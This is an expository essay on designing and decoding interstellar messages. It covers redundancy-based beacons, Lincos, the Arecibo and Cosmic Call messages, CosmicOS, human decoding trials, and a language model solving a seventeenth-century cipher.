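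A compressed message resembles noise, which helps a sender who wants to hide it, but a sender who wants to be noticed has to put some redundancy back. Suppose a compressed message is 1,000 binary digits long. Coin tosses would produce exactly those digits with probability 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰, but the same is true of any other sequence of 1,000 digits, so the receiver has no reason to suspect a sender. If the sender transmits the first 20 digits twice, the message is only 2% longer, and coin tosses would repeat the block with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

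That is still too weak for a large search, because a receiver that checks a million stretches of static should expect about one such repeat by chance. If the sender repeats 40 digits, an overhead of 4%, the expected number of chance repeats falls to about one-millionth. Each time the search doubles, the sender needs one more repeated digit to keep that number the same. The repeated block must also look irregular, because a dead channel would repeat a row of zeros perfectly.

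In *A new class of SETI beacons that contain information* (2012), Harp and colleagues proposed a beacon that sends an information-rich signal and, after a short delay, a copy. The receiver finds the beacon by comparing a recording with a delayed version of itself, a method the researchers demonstrated on a GPS satellite.

Standing out can also cost energy. Brooks, Janin and colleagues (2025), in *A Firefly-inspired Model for Deciphering the Alien*, designed an artificial signal to differ from 158 pulsars, much as fireflies of one species flash differently from their neighbours. The model looks for the signal with the lowest value of

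C = w·s + (1 − w)·e,

where s is the signal's average similarity to the pulsars, e is the fraction of time it is on, and w is the weight given to being distinct. Pulsars are off most of the time, so a signal that stays on longer looks less like one but uses more energy. A real sender would also have to know which natural sources the receiver can see.

### Whether any pattern can prove intent

In *Showing Off to the Universe* (2018), Wolfram argues that no signal could give definitive evidence of intelligence. Simple patterns can't, because nature makes them too. Wind can form hexagons in sand, though Immanuel Kant, as Wolfram recalls, thought a regular hexagon in the sand must have a rational cause. There is also a hexagonal storm pattern around Saturn's north pole. Complicated patterns can't either, because in Wolfram's view turbulent gas around a star soon does more computation than humanity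 ever has.

A sender might try to show purpose, for example by transmitting the solution to a hard mathematical problem. Wolfram answers that a mechanism could have found the solution by trying every possibility. The amount of computation required doesn't show purpose either, because natural systems also do a great deal of computation. An unusually short rule might suggest design (the length of the shortest program for a sequence is its Kolmogorov complexity), but Wolfram objects that the receiver sees only the signal and not the mechanism behind it. Data about the universe that sender and receiver share pose a similar problem, because a physical process can produce a direct image, as light does in a photograph, and a receiver with different senses may not recognize a more abstract diagram.

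All of this counts against proof, but a receiver can get by with odds. The rule for updating them is

odds after = odds before × P(signal | deliberate) / P(signal | natural).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the receiver thinks a deliberate sender would use something like the 40-digit repeat one time in a thousand. Random coin flips would produce it about one time in a trillion, so the ratio is about a billion. If the odds that this stretch of static held a beacon were one to a billion before, they are now about even. A 60-digit repeat would raise the odds to about a million to one in favour.

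Wolfram's point also applies to the denominator. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that some unknown natural process repeats itself exactly in any given stretch. The ratio then can't exceed a thousand, and the odds stay at about a million to one against a beacon, however long the block is. The receiver can reduce this doubt by checking more stretches. If it has already checked a billion and found no repeats, it can almost certainly rule out an unknown process that common.

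The top half is hard to estimate too. Kipping and Wright, in *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* (2023), conclude that an observation's fit with some imagined alien behaviour is not enough unless the range of imagined behaviours has definite limits. If aliens might do anything, any particular signal has little probability under the alien hypothesis. Well-known markers such as the hydrogen line help because a sender who wants to be found has a reason to use them.

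Kipping calculated that if astronomers don't know how often natural processes produce the same sign as life or technology, they would need to examine at least about 10,000 targets, even with a perfect detector, before the results could favour life by ten to one. He suggests comparing two groups of targets, where life should be more common in one group but natural false positives equally common in both. About a quarter of the possible outcomes of such a survey with 24 targets would be strong evidence for life.

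Kipping thinks that a sufficiently elaborate signal could avoid the problem, such as a laser that spells out π to 100 places in binary pulses. It is hard to think of a natural process that would do this. But the digits of π look random, so a receiver would notice nothing unusual in the pulses unless it thought to compare them with π.

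## How a message can teach its own code

A receiver who is sure that a signal is deliberate still has no key to its symbols. Several designers have tried to get around this with a self-interpreting code, a message whose early parts teach the reader how to read the later parts. Some start from arithmetic and build up a logical language, some send pictures, and some send computer programs. The reader always needs some prior understanding to read the first line, and usually needs more at each later step.

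### Lincos, from counting to conversation

The mathematician Hans Freudenthal published the best-known logical language, Lincos (short for *lingua cosmica*), as a book in 1960. Its words are radio signals of different lengths and wavelengths. Most are purely conventional, so a sender could swap any two throughout the message without harm. A few resemble what they stand for, such as four pulses for the number four. Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal's Lincos, Part II* (2026) explains that Freudenthal called these words "ideophonetic" and insisted that their essential features must not change. They give the reader somewhere to start, since a radio signal can't point at an object to show what a word means.

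Bassi, in *Were it Perfect, Would it Work Better?*, sets out the opening lessons in written form, with a dot for each pulse:

```
·····  >  ···
···  <  ·····
····  =  ····
····  +  ··  =  ······
······  −  ··  =  ····
```

The sender repeats each kind of line with many different numbers before going on to the next. Freudenthal (1980), in *Towards a Cosmic Language*, shows why the sums can't come first. Suppose the sender opens with four dots, a signal called POF, two dots, a signal called RIK, and six dots. The reader is supposed to conclude that POF means "plus" and RIK means "equals". But POF could mean "equals" and RIK "subtracted from", which gives "4 equals 2 subtracted from 6". More sums would not help, because a + b = c is true exactly when a = c − b is. Freudenthal therefore puts only one unknown word in each line. The sender first transmits lines such as four dots, RIK, four dots.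 Once the reader takes RIK to mean "equals", the sums show that POF means "plus".

To follow even these few lines, the reader must understand whole numbers, take a group of pulses as a count rather than a rhythm, and expect the sender to transmit true statements. Lincos uses pauses where written logic uses brackets, so the reader must also take a pause as a break and a longer pause as a bigger break. Freudenthal thought the pauses would need no explanation.

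Rows of dots soon become clumsy, so the sender equates them with binary numerals: · = 1, ·· = 10, ··· = 11, ···· = 100. The reader has to work out from this list that a digit's value depends on its place. The sender then introduces variables by following 4 + 3 > 2 + 3, 4 + 13 > 2 + 13 and 4 + 1 > 2 + 1 with 4 + a > 2 + a. The reader should conclude that a stands for any number, although the line would also be true if a named one particular new number. Later texts count against that reading by giving the same letter different values. In one, x + 2 = 7 implies x = 5, and in another, x + a = b implies x = b − a.

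Such pairs of formulas, in which the second always follows from the first, also teach the word for "implies". Freudenthal names a set, such as the prime numbers, only after showing numbers that belong to it and numbers that don't. He teaches "and so on" with fractions whose digits repeat forever. All of this relies on the reader generalizing from examples as the sender expects.

To introduce time, the sender transmits an unknown word, a long pulse, "equals", another unknown word and a number. In Bassi's notation this is Dur ____ = Sec 3. The sender then repeats the text with pulses of other lengths and wavelengths. The reader should notice that the number grows in proportion to the pulse's duration, whatever its wavelength, and conclude that Dur means duration and Sec is a unit of time. To do this, the reader needs equipment that can measure duration and frequency. Freudenthal then starts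 a clock ticking in the background for the rest of the broadcast. The sender transmits a noise, then repeats it inside a sentence that gives the time of the original noise.

The chapter on behavior is the boldest. The sender has no words yet for bodies or movement, so the characters can only talk, and only about mathematics. A typical text begins Ha Inq Hb ?x 2x = 5, meaning that Ha asks Hb for the x such that 2x = 5. Hb answers 5/2, and Ha says Ben. In another text the equation is 4x = 10 and Hb answers 10/4. Although this is correct, Ha says Mal, and says Ben only when Hb reaches 5/2. The reader is meant to infer that Ben and Mal express approval and disapproval rather than "true" and "false". Freudenthal uses similar scenes to teach counting, knowing, wishing, promising and playing games.

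Here the message assumes much more about its reader. Bassi compares the reader to a spectator at a theatre, who must follow invented events as if they were happening. The reader also needs a language of its own that handles context and implication much as human languages do. It must even guess why 10/4 is a poor answer, although preferring fractions in their lowest terms is a habit learned in human schools. Shells and Pebbles points out that Freudenthal faced the reverse of a schoolteacher's problem, because his pupils already know the mathematics and have to learn the language.

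### A logic that interprets itself

Lincos is less formal than it looks. Bassi notes that Freudenthal gives no general rules for its grammar and uses only examples to show how each new word works. Questions that use its word for "why" have the same form as statements. A reader who has misunderstood the grammar may therefore have no clear way to discover the mistake.

Alexander Ollongren of Leiden University designed a new Lincos to deal with this. In *Large-Size Message Construction for ETI*, Ollongren and Vakoch (2004) describe it as a system for annotating long texts in a human language. It uses constructive logic, in which a statement holds only if one can construct an object that establishes it. They call this object a resident of the statement, and write a : A when a is a resident of A. A resident of A → B is a procedure that turns any resident of A into a resident of B.

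Take the rule that from "A and B" one may conclude A. In ordinary logic this is an axiom, or something one justifies from outside with a table of truth values. In Ollongren's system the reader can follow a construction:

1. Let x be a resident of A ∧ B ("A and B").
2. The system contains a general tool, Elim_and, with the form (X → Y → P) → (X ∧ Y) → P for any statements X, Y and P. Given a procedure that makes a resident of P out of residents of X and Y, it makes a resident of P out of a resident of X ∧ Y.
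3. Put A for X, B for Y and A again for P. The tool now needs a procedure that takes residents of A and B and returns a resident of A. "Return the first one" will do.
4. Give the tool this procedure and x. The result is a resident of A, as the rule requires.

Each line has to fit the next, so a reader who has guessed the grammar wrongly will soon find a line that doesn't fit, without needing to ask anyone. Ollongren and Vakoch call this self-interpretation, because the rules of logic and the constructions explain one another inside a closed system.

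The system leaves some rules uninterpreted, and the reader has to accept them as hypotheses. These include Elim_and itself, the rule for combining A with B into "A and B", and modus tollens (if A implies B, and B is not the case, then A is not the case). The combining rule also shows how fragile such a message is. As printed, it supplies a resident of X ∧ Y for any two statements, without requiring residents of X and Y. Taken literally, that makes every statement true. A human logician will see that a condition is missing, but a reader with only the message could not be sure.

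Ollongren and Vakoch also concede that humans and extraterrestrials share no obvious stock of examples. A closed system can show how its symbols relate to one another without linking any of them to the world. Ollongren later compared his proofs with those of Coq, a well-known proof-checking program that uses the same kind of logic, and called the result "relative validation" in *Large-Size Message Construction for ETI, Validation of Lingua Cosmica* (2012). The agreement offers reassurance against errors in the logic, but people trained in the same tradition built both systems. An extraterrestrial reader would still have to recognize the symbols as logic and care whether the lines fit together.

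### Why the Arecibo message has 1,679 bits

A picture could spare the reader much of this reasoning. In November 1974 the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico sent a message of 1,679 binary digits, designed mainly by the astronomer Frank Drake, towards a star cluster. According to *The Arecibo message of November, 1974* (1975), the message shows a counting scheme, five chemical elements, the components and shape of DNA, a human being, the solar system and the telescope.

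The string is one-dimensional, so the reader must work out the row length. Scientific American's *The Arecibo Message, Earth's First Interstellar Transmission, Turns 50* recounts that Drake built the grid as the product of two primes, 23 and 73. Apart from a single line, 1,679 digits can form a complete rectangle in only two ways, with rows of 23 or rows of 73. One more digit would have allowed 38 such rectangles, because 1,680 has 40 divisors. The reader has to count the digits, think to factorize the total and try both widths. Rows of 23 reveal shapes and symmetry, while rows of 73 break up the picture.

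A reader could find the width without thinking of primes. In *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction*, Zenil, Adams and colleagues (2023) tried many widths and measured how simple each resulting grid was. Their main measure cuts the grid into small blocks and looks up how readily very short computer programs produce each block. At the wrong width, cells that belong together end up far apart and the blocks look random. The measured complexity dips sharply when the width is 23. Vakoch points out in *Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math* (Hutson, 2023) that primes can also help a reader confirm a width found some other way.

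The method depends on how the researcher sets it up. In a follow-up, *Reconstruction of Geometric and Structural Aspects of Undeciphered Messages by Information-theoretic Methods*, Zenil and Uthamacumaran (2026) found that the raw score was lowest at a width of 11. The intended width of 23 ranked first only after they corrected for the different shapes of the grids. Shuffled versions of the message rarely gave as strong a result at any width (p = 0.005).

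A reader who knows the row length must still choose whether to lay out the lines of 23 as rows or columns, which end to fill them from and which order to stack them in. These choices give eight versions of the picture, four of them mirror images. Either digit could represent the filled squares, which doubles the total to 16. A measure of simplicity can't determine the reading order because, as Zenil and Uthamacumaran explain, reversing a string changes its ideal complexity by no more than a fixed amount, however long the string is.

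The reader also has to suspect that the string is a picture. Hutson mentions that it could instead be, for example, a database whose entries are lists, or a physics simulation with several measurements for each point in space and time. After finding the grid, the reader must treat some marks as binary numbers and others as drawings, with nothing to show which are which. Zenil and colleagues think the pictures depend almost completely on human visual conventions. A reader without anything like human sight could still compute the grid's width, but would have little reason to interpret a cluster of cells as a body.

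### Later pictures with lessons built in

Yvan Dutil and Stéphane Dumas later combined pictures with Freudenthal's lessons in their introductory primer for the Cosmic Call, a set of radio messages sent to nearby stars from Evpatoria, Ukraine, in 1999 and 2003. Dutil explained in the ThinkQuest interview *Lincos with Dr. Yvan Dutil* that a language of pure logic soon has trouble with complex processes. He and Dumas therefore added diagrams, although he acknowledged that these carry cultural assumptions too.

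Smithsonian magazine's *Annotated Cosmic Call Primer* goes through the 1999 version page by page. The message has 23 square pages, each 127 pixels on a side, with a border and a page number in binary. Page 1 shows each number as a group of dots, a binary numeral and a new symbol for a decimal digit, with an "equals" sign between them. Page 2 uses sums to teach the signs for arithmetic, and page 4 introduces unknowns. The later pages move from mathematics to the physical world. Page 6 has a drawing of a hydrogen atom and describes other elements by their numbers of protons and neutrons. Page 8 gives wavelengths and frequencies of light that hydrogen emits, from which a physicist could work out the metre and the second.

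Dutil and Dumas also dealt with some choices that Arecibo left open. None of their symbols is a rotation or mirror image of another, so a reader who lays the pages out upside down or in reverse will not mix them up. Next to the drawing of a man and a woman, a dotted line shows the path of a falling object to indicate which way is down. That cue works for a reader who already takes the dots as successive positions of one object, a convention of textbook diagrams.

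Jiang, Li and colleagues (2022) proposed a 13-part successor to the Arecibo message in *A Beacon in the Galaxy*. They reused many Cosmic Call symbols and the falling object, but began the message with a different header. It consists of a block of 0s, an equal block of 1s and another equal block of 0s, and is meant to show how long each line is. They considered but rejected a header that counts out primes (00111000001111111, with runs of 2, 3, 5 and 7), partly because it would differ in length from the other lines. A reader still has to guess whether a line is as long as one block or all three, but can quickly try both.

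Jiang and colleagues define the metre and the second by the hydrogen line, whose waves are about 21 centimetres long and last about 0.7 nanoseconds. They also give the sender's position as a list of coordinates for the Sun and 120 star clusters. The list takes about 6,200 bits, and they estimate that a picture would take more than 100,000 and be less accurate. But to use the list, the reader must realize that three long binary numbers in a row describe a point in space. They leave out works of art and pictures of nature, partly because they doubt that people would understand such images from someone else.

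In *Designing an Interstellar Message Based on Natural Language* (September 2026), Won instead proposes sending messages in Korean and English, along with a dictionary. One part of the dictionary pairs words with images, starting with things both sides might know and moving towards human culture, and the other pairs sentences with images, from simple to complex. Won hopes to convey matters such as loneliness and love, which mathematics expresses badly. The reader must recognize what each image depicts and which feature of it the word names. Won grants that the usual obstacles to using natural language remain unresolved, and suggests that a message might serve better as the start of a conversation than as a complete language.

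### CosmicOS, a message to run

A sender can also transmit instructions for the reader to carry out. *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!* (McConnell, 2021) lists what a small programming language needs: marks that open and close a group, arithmetic, comparisons, and ways to choose between two actions, store and fetch values, and define reusable functions. The sender could teach each symbol through solved problems. For example, 2 ? 2 = 4 would fit either addition or multiplication, but 1 ? 1 = 2 rules out multiplication.

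Paul Fitzpatrick, then at MIT, created a complete message of this kind called CosmicOS. The project's page, CosmicOS's *a next-generation Contact message*, labels its four symbols 0, 1, 2 and 3, though the labels are arbitrary. The message begins:

```
0001022330001102233000111022330001111022330001111102233...
```

A reader may first notice that 2 and 3 appear in this opening only in the block 2233. Cutting the string wherever that block occurs gives

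```
00010
000110
0001110
00011110
000111110
```

Every piece starts with 000 and ends with 0, and only the run of 1s in the middle changes. Its length increases by one each time, from 1 to 16, so a reader would naturally guess that the sender is counting. The reader could instead treat all of 02233000, the string between runs, as the separator and would still find the same runs.

Sixteen runs of increasing length are weak evidence for numbers, because a transmitter under test might also produce a steadily lengthening pulse. But after 16 the runs start again with lengths 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, and then 1, 4, 9 and 16. These are the first six primes and the first four squares, and a test pulse would hardly follow them. They also help the reader to choose between different ways of turning a run into a number:

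| How the reader takes a run of 1s | The group after 16 | The next group |
|---|---|---|
| Count the 1s | 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 | 1, 4, 9, 16 |
| Count the 1s and the closing 0 | 3, 4, 6, 8, 12, 14 | 2, 5, 10, 17 |
| Read the 1s as a binary numeral | 3, 7, 31, 127, 2047, 8191 | 1, 15, 511, 65535 |

Counting the 1s immediately gives two familiar lists, the counting numbers and some primes. Comments in the CosmicOS source code confirm this reading, and according to them the reader doesn't yet need to understand the symbols around the numbers. The most tempting mistake is to read the 1s as binary, because 3, 7, 31 and 127 are all prime, but that reading also gives 2047, which is 23 × 89.

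Next comes a new kind of piece:

```
0110010010
011001100110
01100111001110
```

If 00 is a divider, these contain 11, 1, 1; then 11, 11, 11; and then 11, 111, 111. The first run never changes, while the other two grow together. The reader can guess that the first 11 names a relation that holds between 1 and 1, between 2 and 2, and between 3 and 3. (The earlier pieces fit the same pattern if the place for a name is empty, which would explain why they start with three 0s.) The intended relation is equality, but "is at least as large as" and "divides" also hold between every number and itself. To rule them out, the reader needs statements about unequal numbers that use other names, and sums in which this name links the two sides. Whether such examples can ever leave just one reading is a larger question about meaning.

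The middle piece deliberately uses a run of two 1s both as a name and as the number 2. The message has no mark that distinguishes names from numbers. In a post on CosmicOS (2014), the project's site, Fitzpatrick worried about the effect on readers. The message encoded 5 + 15 as (10 5 15), where 10 is the name for addition. He considered using a name such as 345391 instead, which a reader would be less likely to take for a quantity and could search for throughout the message. This would make the message longer but perhaps easier to understand.

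After the opening, the code changes. The symbols 2 and 3 turn out to be opening and closing brackets, and 2233, an empty pair of brackets inside another pair, marks the end of a sentence. Numbers appear in binary between brackets, so 111, which used to mean three, now means seven. Fitzpatrick introduces the basic operations by example, and later ones by both examples and a definition. Every sentence is an expression that comes out true when the reader evaluates it correctly, so a wrong guess about an operation will make some sentences come out false. Readers can therefore check their own understanding, as they can with Ollongren's constructions.

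According to CosmicOS's *Coding for contact*, the lessons go on to conditional expressions and functions such as maximum, minimum and factorial. The reader can then run programs in the message, including a logic circuit simulator, a minimal interpreter for compiled Java programs, and a tiny game that runs on the interpreter. Fitzpatrick took the idea of staging scenes from Freudenthal, and wants simulations to demonstrate behavior as Ha and Hb did in Lincos. In an earlier post on CosmicOS (2014), he explained that he had left out all real information about the physical universe.

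For this to work, the reader has to treat a line of symbols as an instruction and find it natural to apply a function to a value. *Would aliens understand lambda calculus* questions whether this way of thinking is universal. Lambda calculus is a minimal notation for functions, and the kind of programming language that CosmicOS teaches is based on it. The paper draws on cognitive science research that traces mathematical ideas to human brains and bodies. If that research is right, another species might compute well without thinking in functions.

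### Length, lost symbols and hidden assumptions

The designs differ greatly in size, and in what happens when a single symbol goes missing on the way.

| Design | Length | Effect of one missing symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Lincos (1960) | several hundred pages for about 200 words, besides mathematics and logic | spoils one example among many |
| Arecibo (1974) | 1,679 bits | changes the total and shifts the rest of the picture by one cell |
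| Cosmic Call primer (1999) | about 371,000 bits | shifts the rest of the page, with a visible jog in the border |
| Beacon in the Galaxy (2022) | about 204,000 bits | shifts the lines that follow by one cell |
| CosmicOS | 272,615 symbols, or about 545,000 bits | spoils one sentence, after which the separator restores the reader's place |

The Arecibo message is short because it teaches almost nothing before presenting its content. Its main clue is also fragile. If one digit is missing, the reader counts 1,678, which is 2 × 839, and those primes suggest a strip two cells wide. Searching for the simplest grid should cope better with a missing digit, because most of the rows still line up. This method also tolerates some noise that changes digits without removing any. In the test by Zenil and colleagues, the dip at 23 was still visible when about 1.5% of the digits were wrong, but disappeared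 with more errors. When they enlarged the picture by a factor of six in each direction, the method tolerated far more noise, but this requires sending 36 times as many digits.

The Cosmic Call primer uses its extra length to guard against errors. The border recurs at regular intervals in the string, so it shows the width of the page and roughly where a digit has gone missing. The designers also chose symbols that remain distinct when noise damages a few pixels, whereas a single wrong pixel can turn an ordinary 8 into a 0. To save time in the 2003 transmission, they removed the page divisions and made the numerals smaller. They also dropped the page on the Earth's composition, which they thought would confuse more than it helped.

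Lincos and CosmicOS rely on repetition. If a run of seven 1s in the CosmicOS opening arrives as six, the reader sees 6, 6, 8 and can correct the error. By the project's estimate, the message contains 25.3 kilobytes of information, while the full string takes up about 68, so more than half of it is redundant. Errors do more damage later in the message, where a missing bracket can change the structure of a whole definition and a damaged program may not run. The examples that accompany a definition give the reader some chance of repairing it. Lessons that build on one another are also harder to follow when the reader misses the beginning, and McConnell considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would detect a transmission at its very start. He recommends sending the message in segments that the receiver can put in order.

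Error-correcting codes like those used on storage discs can repair long gaps in a message, and they protect it much better than simple repetition. Compression can shrink one photograph of the Earth from 27 megabytes to 0.4, with some loss of detail. A beginner could not decode either, so McConnell proposes teaching a programming language in plain symbols and then sending the decoding program in that language. This suits most of a long message, but the introductory lessons have to remain uncompressed and can use only redundancy that a beginner would notice.

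Pictures require the least reasoning at the start, but they depend the most on the two sides seeing in similar ways. Programs require no shared senses, but the reader has to discover that the symbols are instructions and be willing to carry them out. Lincos requires little more than arithmetic at first, but by its third chapter the reader has to know what a conversation is and why someone would correct a right answer. Most of these designs teach numbers by showing a group of separate marks for the reader to count. A reader who can build a radio telescope can probably count, but is less likely to conclude from three pulses and a gap that the number of pulses is what matters.

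## What happened when people and machines tried to decode such messages

No extraterrestrial is known to have read any of these messages, so designers can test them only on people and computers. Drake ran the first such test more than a decade before the Arecibo transmission. He mailed a string of binary digits to the people who had attended a 1961 meeting at Green Bank on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. According to BBC Science Focus' *Alien contact*, he described it in his note as a hypothetical message from outer space, gave its length as 551 digits and asked, "What does it mean?" As with the Arecibo message, the length is the product of two primes, in this case 19 and 29. Arranged in the correct grid, the digits form a picture of a human, the solar system, and atoms of carbon and oxygen.

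Nine people received the string and one replied. The engineer Bernard Oliver sent back a string that Drake arranged into a picture of a martini glass with an olive in it. Scientific American counts this as a successful decoding. Oliver had clearly found the grid, but his reply doesn't show how much of the original picture he understood. In *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media*, the astronomer Heller (2017) considers the message's content hardly interpretable even for an educated human. But about a year after Oliver's reply, Drake heard from an electronics engineer who had seen the message in a magazine for amateur code-breakers and had worked it out.

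### A message in logic, and one reader with twelve hours

Michael Busch, a planetary scientist, and Rachel Reddick, a physicist, knew of no test showing whether a stranger could read either the Arecibo message or the Cosmic Call, so they tested a message of their own (*Testing SETI Message Designs*, 2009). Busch wrote it in a logical language without pictures, and Reddick tried to read it. The message had 113,960 symbols, each a 0, 1, 2 or 3, grouped into words of eight. It repeated its content about three times, so it held roughly 75,000 bits of distinct material. Reddick's copy lacked the first 10 to 20% and about 2% of the rest, as if she had tuned in late and her receiver had sometimes failed.

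She worked mostly with pencil and paper and a search-and-replace command. Two words, 00000000 and 00010000, were far more common than the others and occurred almost equally often. The second often came just before the first, but the first never came just before the second. Reddick concluded that they were opening and closing brackets. This let her cut the text into statements such as

```
( 10000003 01000001 10000003 )
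( 10000001 01000100 20000001 )
```

The word 01000001 always stood between identical words and 01000100 between different ones, so she took them to mean "equals" and "does not equal". A number began with 1 if it was positive and 2 if it was negative. The second line therefore means that 1 does not equal −1. Arithmetic followed, then π, the number e and the quadratic formula.

Reddick found the step from mathematics to physics hardest. The message gave some physical constants as bare numbers, such as 1836.15267, the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's. It then used formulas to connect these numbers to units of mass, length and charge. Once she had recognized the units, the rest was fairly easy, and after about twelve hours she had accurately decoded descriptions of the Sun, the planets and the Earth's atmosphere.

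Much of this was recognition rather than learning. Reddick spotted the formulas for hydrogen, oxygen and water and used them as a shortcut, and she already knew what the Sun is made of. The decoded text that Busch and Reddick print gives e as 2.78183 instead of 2.71828. A physicist knows the correct value and can ignore the mistake, but a reader who had never seen e before would find the text inconsistent, because it also gives e² as 7.38906, the square of the correct value.

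Five undergraduates also tried to decode the message, for up to an hour each. Three found the brackets, and two of those also worked out the signs for "equals" and "does not equal" and the notation for whole numbers. Busch and Reddick would have liked them to spend longer. So only one person attempted the whole message. Her training was similar to the author's, and she knew in advance that the message was not a picture.

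Reddick also received one of the Cosmic Call messages and found it "trivial". She changed the width of her text editor's window until the pictures appeared. This was the quickest success in any of these trials, but it was in finding the layout, and Busch and Reddick do not report how well she understood the symbols on the pages or how long that took. They defend their own design for its compactness, estimating that the Cosmic Call needed about 2.5 times as many bits to convey similar information.

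### Heller's two million digits

Heller wanted a larger audience, so on 26 April 2016 he posted 1,902,341 binary digits on Twitter and Facebook and invited anyone to decode them by 3 June. The number equals 7 × 359 × 757, and the digits form seven pages of 359 by 757 pixels. The first page is a frame, the second counts from 0 to 756 in binary, and the third lists prime numbers. The other four show a wave, an alien, its radio telescope and some astronomical bodies.

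Each of these four pictures has two long binary numbers above it. On the page with the wave, these numbers give the signal's wavelength (66.3 centimetres) and its travel time (50 years) in the sender's own units. The numbers above the alien are 3.695 and 3.6 times as large. A reader can therefore infer that the alien is 2.45 metres tall (3.695 × 66.3 centimetres) and lives 180 years (3.6 × 50 years) without knowing what the sender's units are.

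Some solvers noticed that the units were about 2.5 times larger than the Planck length and Planck time. Heller had deliberately defined them with h instead of ħ, one of the arbitrary choices that caused problems for Wright's comb of frequencies. It caused none here because both sides could measure the wavelength and knew the distance.

Heller received 305 replies, including questions, requests for hints and insults. Sixty-six contained correct solutions, which came from 71 people, including two high school students. The first solutions arrived the day after he posted the message. He estimates that only about half of the correct solutions were fully independent. Few replies were correct before 7 May, when someone published a spoiler on Reddit and Heller released three hints, and most were correct afterwards. Nobody knows how many people tried and gave up, so the success rate cannot be calculated.

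Heller also gave solvers of the challenge a lot of help with the meaning. He told them that the pulses stood for binary digits, and he asked six questions, including how tall the aliens were and how long they lived. Solvers who have been asked for a height will look for one above the drawing of a body. Heller acknowledges that a better experiment would have to show that people make the same connection without such questions. He also marked every answer right or wrong, which no one would do for the receiver of a real message.

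No correct answers came from Africa, China or India. Heller suggests that this may partly be because the call was in English. If so, a shared language helped determine who took part in a test of communicating without shared conventions.

### A Sign in Space

An art project called A Sign in Space gave its solvers much less guidance. In May 2023 a European Space Agency (ESA) spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a simulated alien message that an artist, a programmer and a scientist had devised, according to Scientific American's *Can You Decode an Alien Message?* Three observatories picked up the signal and released the raw data. ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024) reports that an online community of 5,000 volunteers extracted the message in ten days. At that point they had an image of white dots on a black background but did not know what it meant.

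The next step took about a year. According to the online magazine of the retailer Galaxus, Ken Chaffin and his daughter Keli used the data as the starting point for a cellular automaton, a program in which each cell of a grid changes its value by simple rules. They told CNN, in a story that KVIA carried, that they had spent thousands of hours trying ideas and running simulations. Eventually the dots formed five clusters. The Independent's *Remember the ‘alien’ signal sent by Mars orbiter?* describes blocks of 1, 6, 7 or 8 pixels, which the Chaffins read as the atomic numbers of hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen. They recognized the clusters as diagrams of five amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Ken Chaffin called the style of diagram "universal (hopefully)".

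The artist, Daniela de Paulis, received their solution on 7 June 2024 and accepted it. But she told ESA that they had found only "the ingredients of the recipe", and that people still had to interpret it. The message thus had at least three layers. Thousands of people together recovered the first in days, and one pair is known to have recovered the second. The third, the interpretation, remained unresolved even though the sender was alive and on the same planet.

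The Chaffins could also check their answer with someone who knew whether it was right. A solver working on a real message might find many suggestive patterns after thousands of hours of simulation, with no one to confirm which one the sender intended.

### Recovering the shape by computer

The method that Zenil and colleagues call agnostic looks for the row length that gives the simplest grid, which automates what Reddick did with the window of her text editor. It scores blocks of 4 by 4 cells using a table, which researchers made by running a huge number of very small programs and recording what each one printed. If a fraction P of these programs print a certain block, its estimated complexity is −log₂ P. A block that one program in a thousand prints has a complexity of about 10 bits, and one that one in a million prints has about 20. Blocks of plain background or straight edges have low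 complexity, and the correct width produces more of them.

The method recovered the width of the Arecibo message, and Zenil and colleagues also tried it on other pictures. With six very different images, the correct dimension was always among the top three candidates and came first for four. The researchers then tested 102 photographs of everyday objects, first enlarging each one 36-fold as they had in their noise test, and the correct dimension had the lowest complexity about 80% of the time. Some of the failures came close, because many of the lines still match up at half or double the true width.

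The method also works only if the message contains some pattern. If the sender has compressed the picture thoroughly, every arrangement looks equally random. A deceptive sender could presumably defeat the method too, and Zenil and colleagues assume that nobody is trying to mislead the receiver.

*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of the field, credits the method with inferring that the Arecibo message was two-dimensional. But the researchers compared only two-dimensional grids in that test. They showed that the program could find the right rectangle, but not that it could detect that the string was a picture.

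*Local Compositional Complexity* (2025) reports a similar result with a different measure, which scores how far an image is built from parts that combine with their neighbours. This score also picks out the correct shape of the Arecibo message, although the program has no information about what human bodies or antennas look like. It suggests that the string contains a message, because the string scores higher than a random bitmap of the same length could. The measure would probably miss a message organized in some other way.

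A reader needs the right grid to see the drawing of the human, but the grid doesn't explain what the drawing depicts. The program used by Zenil and colleagues returns only a grid dimension, 23, which supports only part of their claim to have established a deep connection between geometry and meaning. In A Sign in Space, the Chaffins already had the image and still needed a year to interpret it.

### Language models on old ciphers and new codes

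Language models might do better with meaning, but nobody appears to have published a trial in which one decodes an interstellar message. Famous messages such as the Arecibo message, the Cosmic Call and Heller's challenge would make poor tests, because explanations of them are online and a model may have learned the answers during training.

A cipher that no one has solved avoids this problem. In *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, Jaff (2026) describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to find an unsolved cipher and solve it. The model chose two lines of 32 numbers that Sir Thomas Urquhart printed at the end of a book in 1653, and found a solution after 44 minutes. Earlier solvers had looked for an outside table that would turn the numbers into letters. The key was the book itself, which has 32 short sections just before the cipher. The first number in each line gives the position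 of a word in the first section, the second number gives the position of a word in the second section, and so on. The initials of these words spell a rhymed prayer that begins "O God uphold King Charls the Second".

This solution is convincing because the rule leaves so little to adjust. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, so a short text can be decoded into many different messages. But English is predictable enough that, with each additional letter, only about one in nine of the remaining wrong keys still produces sensible text. After about 28 letters, the right key is probably the only one left. Urquhart's rule has no table of replacements to choose from, and it produces 64 letters of rhyming English, so coincidence is hardly possible.

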